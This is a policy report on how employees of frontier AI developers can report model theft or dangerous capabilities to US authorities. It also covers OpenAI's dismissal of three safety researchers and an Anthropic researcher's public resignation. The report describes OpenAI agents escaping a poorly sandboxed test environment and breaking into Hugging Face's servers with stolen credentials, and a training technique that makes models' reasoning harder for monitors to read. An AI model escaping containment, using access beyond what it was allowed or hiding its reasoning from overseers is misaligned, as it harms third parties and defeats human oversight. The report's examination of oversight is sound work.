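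The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would be a more promising office to receive a report of model theft if it enforced a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. Unless another control covers the weights, sending them abroad may not be an export offence.

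Even with such a control, the company in this example is the victim of a theft and did not choose to export anything. BIS would be a better recipient if the engineer had found that an executive deliberately gave a foreign partner access to controlled technology. The criminal law against retaliation would probably cover a truthful report to BIS investigators, but she would depend on a prosecutor to enforce it, as she would after a report to the FBI.

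### CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly called CAISI, tests advanced AI for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. Its staff would probably understand better than most FBI agents why stolen weights matter.

NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is, according to its main web page, the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It cannot demand a company's logs or punish anyone.

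The page has no form for company employees and no policy on protecting a source's identity, and the only contact it lists is for the media. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gave an email address for questions and comments, but an ordinary inbox is a poor place to send evidence of espionage. The engineer could write to a CAISSI official she had met during a model test, but that would depend on whom she knew, and the official would have no published procedure to follow.

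### Inspectors general and Congress

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and misconduct in a federal agency and its programmes. The Commerce Department's inspector general covers BIS and CAISI, the Justice Department's covers the FBI, and the Department of Homeland Security's covers CISA. All three run hotlines, but they have little authority over a private company that receives no government money.

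The engineer could turn to an inspector general if her report went missing within an agency. For example, if she warned a CAISI official who hid the warning to avoid embarrassing the company, the Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate the official. The law restricts inspectors general from revealing the names of agency employees who complain to them, but it does not expressly extend this protection to outsiders.

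Congressional committees can demand documents, summon executives and hold hearings. A letter from a senator can get a company's attention quickly, as Grassley's to OpenAI did in 2024. Several committees might be interested in a model theft, including those on intelligence, commerce, the courts and competition with China. A House office advises members' staff on handling whistleblowers but does not investigate cases.

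Public records law does not apply to Congress, so the company could not get the engineer's letter with a records request. But no general statute requires a member of Congress to keep her name secret, and politicians sometimes have reasons to publicise what they learn. Federal law also gives her little protection. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report fraud to Congress, but she works for a private company. Committees can ignore her, and even an interested one cannot order the company to secure its servers.

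### If nobody has committed a crime

Now suppose that nobody has stolen anything, but the engineer learns that a new model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company publishes an honest summary of the test results, breaks no promise in its safety framework and releases the model.

The FBI is the best office to take a report of model theft, but it is a poor fit for a report about a company releasing a lawful product. Its agents who specialise in weapons of mass destruction would act on evidence that a particular user was trying to build one. They have no obvious reason to investigate the company for the release itself. CISA would have no intrusion to respond to, and BIS would probably have no illegal export to investigate.

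CAISI is the closest match because it studies this kind of risk, but it cannot stop the release. A congressional committee could question the company in public, but arranging that might take weeks. The employee has also lost the federal protections that depend on a suspected crime, including the trade-secret immunity. SB 53 might still protect her if she counts as a covered employee, because CAISI is presumably a "federal authority" under that law.

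The table compares the recipients for an employee of a private company without federal contracts. None of them has a general duty to act on her report or tell her the outcome.

| Recipient | Power over the company | Way in for an employee | Confidentiality | Federal law against retaliation | Value if there is no crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Can investigate crimes and get search warrants | Public tip form, name optional | Can protect a source's name, but she may have to testify | A criminal statute that only prosecutors can use | Low, unless someone is planning an attack |
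| CISA | Mostly helps victims who consent | General incident form and telephone line | Depends mainly on the agency's own practice | None specific to these reports | Low |
| BIS | Can investigate and punish illegal exports | General tip form and hotline | Law limits what it can publish | The same criminal statute, for reports to its investigators | Low |
| CAISSI | None, tests models by agreement | Main page lists only a media contact | Main page gives no policy | None specific to these reports | Best technical match, but cannot stop a release |
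| Inspectors general | Little, because they oversee agencies | Hotlines | Strongest for agency employees | None specific to these reports | Low, unless an agency mishandled a warning |
| Congressional committees | Can demand documents and testimony | Members and committee staff | No general statute | None for most private companies | Can bring attention, but cannot stop a release |

### Finding the right office

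An employee would struggle to compile this table while worrying about her job. The AIWI Contact Hub quotes a common complaint from insiders, "I can only go to a journalist or a lawyer," and lists nonprofit organisations in response. One of them, Whistleblower Aid, specialises in helping people from sensitive jobs in technology, government and national security. Another, Psst, keeps encrypted reports and matches similar ones so that people with the same concern can come forward together. These groups can help an employee choose an office, but they cannot investigate a theft.

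*Whistleblower Protections*, a guide by the AI advocacy group Encode, lists five federal programmes, which cover false statements by public companies, commodities trading, corporate fraud, workplace safety and fraud against the government. None is specific to AI or clearly suited to a report that a foreign state has stolen from a private company.

The government has done more to work out how companies should report. In May 2026, a NIST workshop on AI incidents attracted more than 400 people. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), defined incident reporting as formally notifying "a designated government body or authority". When NIST published its findings in November, it still listed clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work.

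Designating one office would be fairly cheap. The office would need a secure form, a few people with security clearances, and agreements on when to call the FBI or another agency. An engineer could then report evidence without first knowing whether it concerned espionage, an export offence or a dangerous capability. The main objection is that a central office would hold unusually sensitive material about every leading developer, which would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

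### If the company is a federal contractor

In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Employees of contractors have a protection that the engineer has lacked so far.

A law known by its place in the US Code, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, covers employees of contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients at most civilian agencies. Another, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, has very similar rules for the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of:

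- a violation of law related to a federal contract or grant
- gross mismanagement of a contract or grant, gross waste of federal money, or abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The employee can report to a member of Congress, a representative of a congressional committee, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), or the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies. She can also tell the official who manages the company's contract or grant, a court or grand jury, or someone at the company responsible for handling misconduct. The FBI qualifies because it is part of the Justice Department. CISA probably doesn't, because it isn't a law enforcement agency, and a CAISI official would qualify only if they managed the company's contract or grant.

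In the theft case, the engineer would have to connect the violation to a contract. That should be possible if an agency uses the stolen model, but harder if it is a research model that no agency has bought. Many defence contractors have a clearer duty, because a standard clause requires them to tell the Defense Department within 72 hours about cyber incidents that affect certain defence information or the systems that hold it. If the weights were on such a system, the managers broke the contract's rules by staying silent, and she could report that.

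The bigger change is in the case that involves no crime. The statutes do not expressly require a danger to public health or safety to relate to a contract. An engineer who tells an inspector general about the bioweapons result therefore has a good argument that the statutes protect her, even if no agency has bought the model, though a court might require some connection to a contract. The theft case fits this ground less well, because she would have to explain how the stolen weights endanger the public.

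If the company fires her, she has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency can then order the company to reinstate her and pay what she lost. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show only that the report was a contributing factor in her firing, as Murray did against UBS. The company cannot force her into private arbitration.

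Contractors are also subject to the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that defraud the government. If the developer told an agency it had security controls it knew were missing, the engineer could sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The act has its own protection against retaliation, which includes double back pay. It would not help her if the theft happened even though the developer had been honest about its security.

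In April 2026, the Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, which would strengthen the contractor statutes. Among other changes, it would protect people who refuse an illegal order. If the managers told the engineer to delete the logs in breach of the contract's rules, she could refuse and would have a claim if they punished her. The House must also approve the bill, which would still cover only companies that do business with the government.

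### If the information is classified

Information usually becomes classified only when an official classifies it, but under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private company produced it. A model's answer to a test question could therefore contain classified information that its developer never received from the government.

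More AI staff may soon handle classified material. The White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and officials can share their assessments with developers. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order makes it government policy to protect American technology from theft, but it creates no reporting channel for developers' employees.

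If the engineer's evidence is classified, she can give it only to people who have both the right clearance and a need to know, and she must use a secure system. The FBI's public tip form is not such a system, but she could, without describing the secret, ask a field office to arrange a meeting with a cleared agent. CAISI says on its website that it leads unclassified evaluations. Many congressional staff have no clearance, and she can never lawfully give classified evidence to a journalist.

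The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets people who work for intelligence agencies, including contractors' employees, report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. An NSA contractor, for example, could use this procedure. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee can still go to those committees after telling the inspector general and getting instructions on how to contact the committees securely.

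An urgent concern is, roughly, a serious problem, abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity. A dangerous flaw in a model that the NSA uses to analyse intelligence might qualify, but the theft of a commercial model might not, even if the model has been through a classified test. If it doesn't, the FBI would be a better choice.

The contractor statutes do not cover disclosures about an intelligence agency's activities, or information someone discovered while working for one. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. § 3234, forbids retaliation against these workers for lawful reports. But the executive branch enforces it, so a worker cannot take her case to a jury. She could also lose her security clearance, which in this kind of job may be as bad as being fired.

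If only part of the evidence is classified, she can report the rest in the ordinary way. The date of a file transfer and the address of a foreign server may not be classified, even if the model's score on an NSA test is. She could be prosecuted if she misjudges which parts are classified.

### CAISSI's independence and resources

CAISSI is the federal office whose work is closest to the engineer's problem, so proposals for a reporting channel would often involve it. But its independence from the White House is in doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, cites two former government officials who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously because they feared repercussions for people who still worked at the centre.

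An earlier report fits with theirs. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised an October article in The Information, which said the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had invited both men to co-manage CAISSI about six months before. An unnamed White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

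Critics worry that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or that officials could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be true. An employee with an urgent warning might benefit from a recipient who can reach the president's advisers in an hour, but she might also fear that those advisers would mention the warning to her chief executive, whom they meet regularly.

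CAISI needs money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to ABC News. Its leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. An employee who built trust with one director could easily have to deal with another.

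The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. The claim that it had stopped publishing was too broad by the end of November, because on November 24 CAISSI asked for public comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people to do things. Such guidance is useful, but the public cannot learn from it how a particular American model performed.

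The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and had commissioned his science and technology advisers to write a report on risks. It also promised to maintain American leadership for the benefit of the American people. The statement did not address whether CAISSI's staff can receive and handle a warning about a politically important company without interference.

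### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
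2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

The third and fourth layers might help the engineer. An outside auditor who asked her about security would be harder for her managers to ignore than she is. But the auditor has no government authority, and none of the four layers gives employees a way to contact the government. The accord also creates no new legal duties, so ignoring it is not in itself a violation that employees can report. A company that falsely claims in public to comply, though, might be misleading investors, or breaking SB 53 if the claim concerns catastrophic risk.

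Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he planned to name someone to oversee it and that he suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

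Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that companies need to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after several companies' models had hacked outside systems. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitments "a start", and according to the text, it may later make sense to turn them into law.

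Trump also said he was leaving the job to the companies because it was very hard for outsiders to examine such complex models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is a reasonable description of the problem, but the difficulty makes employees more important, because they already understand the models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The CIA has no police powers inside the United States, but the FBI could already investigate the theft if someone reported it.

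## OpenAI's internal channels and its dismissal of three safety researchers

An employee who worries about a model will usually tell someone at the company long before she considers going to the FBI. Her employer may have promised to protect employees who raise concerns, but she will probably also look at what happened to colleagues who did. The most recent example at OpenAI is the dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026. OpenAI says the researchers mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say the company punished them for their safety work.

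### What company policies promise

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, and later published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. The index added that OpenAI had done so only after journalists revealed its non-disparagement terms.

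Anthropic made some of its promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Under the October 2024 version, staff could anonymously tell an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, that the company was not following the policy. Anthropic promised to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation, and to provide a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. These promises covered only breaches of the policy, so they did little for an engineer who thought the policy itself was too weak.

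If a company publishes its policy, outsiders can check whether it covers contractors and former staff, and whether an executive could investigate a complaint about himself. In 2025, AIWI and a coalition of other groups asked frontier developers to publish their policies, along with evidence that the policies work, such as how many reports a company receives and how many people complain of retaliation after making one. SB 53 has since required the largest developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel, but it doesn't require them to publish the channel's rules.

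Even a good policy gives employees limited protection, because American employers can generally fire people for any reason the law does not forbid. A worker who relies only on a promise in a company policy will often have no claim in court.

### What staff say in surveys

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

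The 82% figure is weak evidence about frontier developers. The survey question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the figure would include people who let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy as well as people who said nothing about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" can also include many people who have never worked on a frontier model. And 72% of the respondents said they would support a pause on AI capabilities, so they may have been more worried than most of their colleagues. The answers about equity are more useful, because they suggest the threat in OpenAI's old exit agreements would still frighten people.

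AIWI designed a survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI worked with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. The main part takes five minutes and an optional second part takes ten.

Respondents do not have to name their employer or answer any particular question, which makes it harder to tell whether they work at these companies. AIWI includes trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory responses. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This may be harmless, but it could put off the most cautious employees, whose views would be especially valuable.

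### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

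In an August 10 letter to Altman, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days. OpenAI replied on August 31. Two days later, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the reply insufficient because the company had still not released its logs. In his second letter, also from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), he said the reply revealed significant security errors, including improper "sandboxing", the practice of sealing off a test so that the model can't reach other systems.

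Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) gives this account in its summary of a later letter from House Democrats, which cited *The New York Times*. OpenAI's August reply to Casar did not mention the warnings.

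If the account is right, the employees easily reached executives who could fix the problem, but the executives put the release schedule first. A hotline to the same executives would probably have made no difference, but an outside body with the power to delay a test might have.

OpenAI later produced some evidence that the employees had been right. On October 29, it said that it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident and that they had flagged the breach more than 30 hours before it happened. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the replay may exaggerate how well the monitors would have worked at the time. But it suggests better monitoring could have given the company a chance to step in.

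### The outside investigation

OpenAI let two external evaluators examine its internal records of the hack. They were METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. External evaluators independently test a company's models or safety practices but have no government authority. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), METR and Redwood's report showed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved, though the two organisations described their investigation as "brief".

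Evaluators rely heavily on a company's staff, who know which records exist and what they mean. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact. His colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation.

On September 12, Altman said that OpenAI would expand outside evaluators' access and called giving them "employee-like access" a great idea. Later that month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord, which also calls for independent evaluators. On October 1, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

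### The search for a leak

On September 1, a few weeks before the dismissals, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance while making its reasoning harder to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat or escape. Korbak had investigated why this monitoring had become harder with Astra-class models, and Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable.

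Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting on OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. In September, its security team called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Greenblatt.

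Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. People who work on sensitive subjects often use them to protect ordinary conversations, and AIWI recommends Signal to staff who want to contact it. But an innocent employee who uses disappearing messages will find it harder to clear her name, because she can't produce them to show that they were harmless.

Searching a phone could also expose a real whistleblower, because it may hold her messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a government office. California generally forbids employers to ask staff for access to their personal social media, which the law defines broadly enough to include text messages. But employers may ask if they reasonably believe the material is relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

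### The researchers' account

The three published an open letter on October 8, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied that they were the source for The Information's article and said that it had undermined their own work. They also said that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. Each of them gave a different account of the reason for the dismissal:

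- Korbak said OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. It gave him no details and nothing in writing. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
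- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's emails appeared in her inbox alongside her own, she accidentally opened a sensitive one, and she told the executive within minutes.

The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to stop making models harder to monitor, and to explain clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. The three feared that the company would use their dismissals to justify limiting its work with METR. They warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

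### OpenAI's account

OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

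OpenAI gave reporters a little more detail, telling NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had found "a pattern of misconduct". OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

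OpenAI has good reasons to protect its secrets. Details of a new model's design can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government, even if the person who shares them means well. An employer may also have to keep some of its evidence private, because publishing it could reveal the secret or expose other employees. But OpenAI could privately give the three researchers a specific written explanation, and Korbak and Balesni both say they never received one.

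### What the two sides agree on

The two sides agree that OpenAI fired the three researchers, that all three worked on safety, and that Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. They also agree that Korbak and Balesni talked to outside experts, at least partly in the normal course of their jobs. Wang acknowledges that she opened an executive's email.

The two sides disagree about whether those conversations broke the rules. OpenAI says its policies are clear. Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing its policies "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation, and that Korbak "made every effort" to follow them as they stood. An employee and a security officer could honestly disagree about whether the employee had permission to share something. Balesni could also have removed everything he considered sensitive but left in something OpenAI wanted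 to protect.

OpenAI's statements leave it unclear how much Korbak's contact with METR mattered. The company did not link the dismissals to METR when it answered Forlini. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the three employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that this work was part of the problem. Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him is therefore plausible, even if the company also had other reasons for the dismissals. METR declined to comment on them.

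*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch works for AIWI, which campaigns for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but a company can reasonably give evaluators broad access through an official agreement while forbidding individual employees to decide what else to send them. The argument would be stronger if it turned out that Korbak had given METR only information that the agreement already entitled it to see.

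### The letter from Congress

On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by November 13. They asked what the three researchers had shared, who had received it, and why sharing it was a reason to fire them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

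According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The lawmakers asked it to continue the pause until there was independent oversight. They could not compel OpenAI to comply, because a letter from individual members lacks the force of a committee subpoena.

The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term doesn't quite fit, because they don't claim to have reported lawbreaking or a specific danger to anyone outside the company. They describe themselves as safety researchers who consulted outside experts because their work required it. Their legal position may be weaker as a result.

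### Would the law protect a report to an evaluator?

Whistleblower laws probably do not protect reports to evaluators in most cases. California's section 1102.5 does not cover them because an evaluator is not a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague, and having "employee-like access" to a company does not make an evaluator an employee. SB 53, New York's section 740, Dodd-Frank and the federal statutes for contractors' staff also omit evaluators from the recipients they cover.

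Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud to a person "working for the employer" who has authority to investigate misconduct. An employee of a listed company could argue that this includes an evaluator the company hired to investigate an incident. The argument might fail if the evaluator's contract only allowed it to examine models, and it would not have helped the three researchers, because OpenAI is private.

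The company's permission matters more in Europe. The EU's Whistleblower Directive lets a company hire an outside organisation to run its internal channel, so if a developer hired METR to do this, staff who reported to METR would be as protected as if they had reported to the company. British law has a similar rule for disclosures made under a procedure the employer has authorised. A contract that only lets an evaluator test models would probably not be enough under either law.

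The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to a nonprofit that tests models, such as METR, so an employee who sends METR an internal test result relies on her employer's permission. If the permission is vague, the employer can later decide that she exceeded it.

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer learns that the company switched off a monitoring system that its published framework requires. Section 1102.5 protects her if she tells California's Attorney General, because she has reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking SB 53, but she may have no legal protection if she tells METR. METR would probably understand the problem faster, but it cannot make the company switch the system back on.

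Legislators have some reason to treat reports to public officials and reports to evaluators differently. A public official has legal duties and can start an investigation, while almost anybody can set up an organisation and call it an evaluator. People also move easily between evaluators and companies. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for several developers. A law could deal with this by protecting reports to an evaluator only if a government has approved it or the company has hired it.

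The three might have a better legal claim based on what they told people inside OpenAI. If one of them had warned a manager about a suspected violation of SB 53, the warning would be a protected disclosure under section 1102.5, and OpenAI would face the same contributing-factor test as UBS did in Trevor Murray's case. But the open letter describes a campaign for safer practices and doesn't mention a report of lawbreaking.

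### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had given a similar reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on one of its safety teams. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and had shared it with some board members after a serious security incident. He said the company then gave him a formal warning and, when it later fired him, told him that the memo was a major reason. As for the leak, he said he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about safety after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the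 concerns he had raised internally, including with the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

Even if Aschenbrenner was right about the company's motive, he might have had no claim. He had reported to people inside the company, which section 1102.5 allows, but weak security around AI secrets was not in itself illegal. SB 53 did not exist yet, but under it a safety employee today could argue that a similar memo describes a breach of the security practices in the company's framework.

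In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called this "absolutely false". Her case differs from the other two because OpenAI did not accuse her of mishandling information.

These disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because an employee can raise a valid safety concern and also break a rule. Causation tests exist partly for such cases, but a court can apply them only if the employee made a protected disclosure. OpenAI could at least reduce the number of disputes about leaks by publishing a rule about who approves material before it is shared with outsiders. Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had checked or edited material before sharing it, and with such a rule they would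 have known whether that was enough. The three researchers asked for clear rules of this kind, and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations.

### Asking an expert without revealing secrets

Some employees need to know whether a problem is serious before they decide whether to report it. AIWI offers them a service called Third Opinion, which puts their questions to independent experts. It works as follows:

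1. The employee sends AIWI a question through a secure form, without giving her name or any confidential information.
2. She and AIWI identify experts who could answer it.
3. AIWI approaches the experts in confidence and passes their answers back through an anonymous, encrypted tool.
4. If she is still worried, AIWI helps her find lawyers or a whistleblower organisation, and can help with the cost. It can also introduce the experts to her lawyers where the law permits.

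For example, an engineer who has learned that her company stopped monitoring one type of training run could ask whether leaving such runs unmonitored is normal and what might go wrong, without naming the company or the model. An expert might tell her that other safeguards usually cover the gap. She may then decide not to report anything, since using the service doesn't commit her to going further.

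A question vague enough to be safe may be too vague to answer well. An expert might need to know how capable the model is or what tools it can use, and a few such details could identify the company to someone who works in the field. Her messages with AIWI are probably not legally privileged, since AIWI refers people to other organisations for privileged advice.

Using Third Opinion is more cautious than messaging an outside researcher on Signal, because the employee stays anonymous and is told at the start to leave out confidential information. But her employer's rules might still forbid the conversation. After the October dismissals, an OpenAI employee could reasonably want to ask a lawyer about those rules before consulting an expert about the model. AIWI says most insiders seek support far too late.

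## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and warnings made in public

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, quit and took his concerns directly to the public about three weeks before OpenAI fired its three safety researchers. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on the social network X.

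### What Coxon wrote

Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic and that neither company was acting responsibly. He said they were racing to build AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes much of the thread. In it, Coxon said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He believed Anthropic understood the danger but thought it had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

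The first post had over 115 million views the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and 169 million by September 13, according to paddo. When Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned with a similar complaint in May 2024, his post reached about 6 million. (X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people is smaller.)

The publicity was partly planned. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. But Amrith Ramkumar, who reported on the resignation, said in an interview carried by OPB that the timing also mattered, because several AI systems had recently hacked other companies. He was struck that Coxon's colleagues backed him instead of distancing themselves.

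### Anthropic's response

Anthropic said in its official statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that Coxon was "correct". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan that was "clearly on track". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

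Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But he did not accept Coxon's remedy. In an essay the day before, he had called for the industry to pace itself but wrote that this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. This is evidence against the suspicion that talk of doom is a form of marketing. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised it just as harshly.

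### General warnings and specific facts

Coxon's posts were almost entirely a general warning about the direction of the industry or the chance of a disaster, rather than a specific disclosure of an event, a system or a broken promise that somebody else could check. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process".

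That was candid of him, but it means his posts gave California's Attorney General and the SEC very little to investigate. Anthropic had also warned investors of the danger. Its listing documents mentioned "existential risks to humanity", according to a story linked in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

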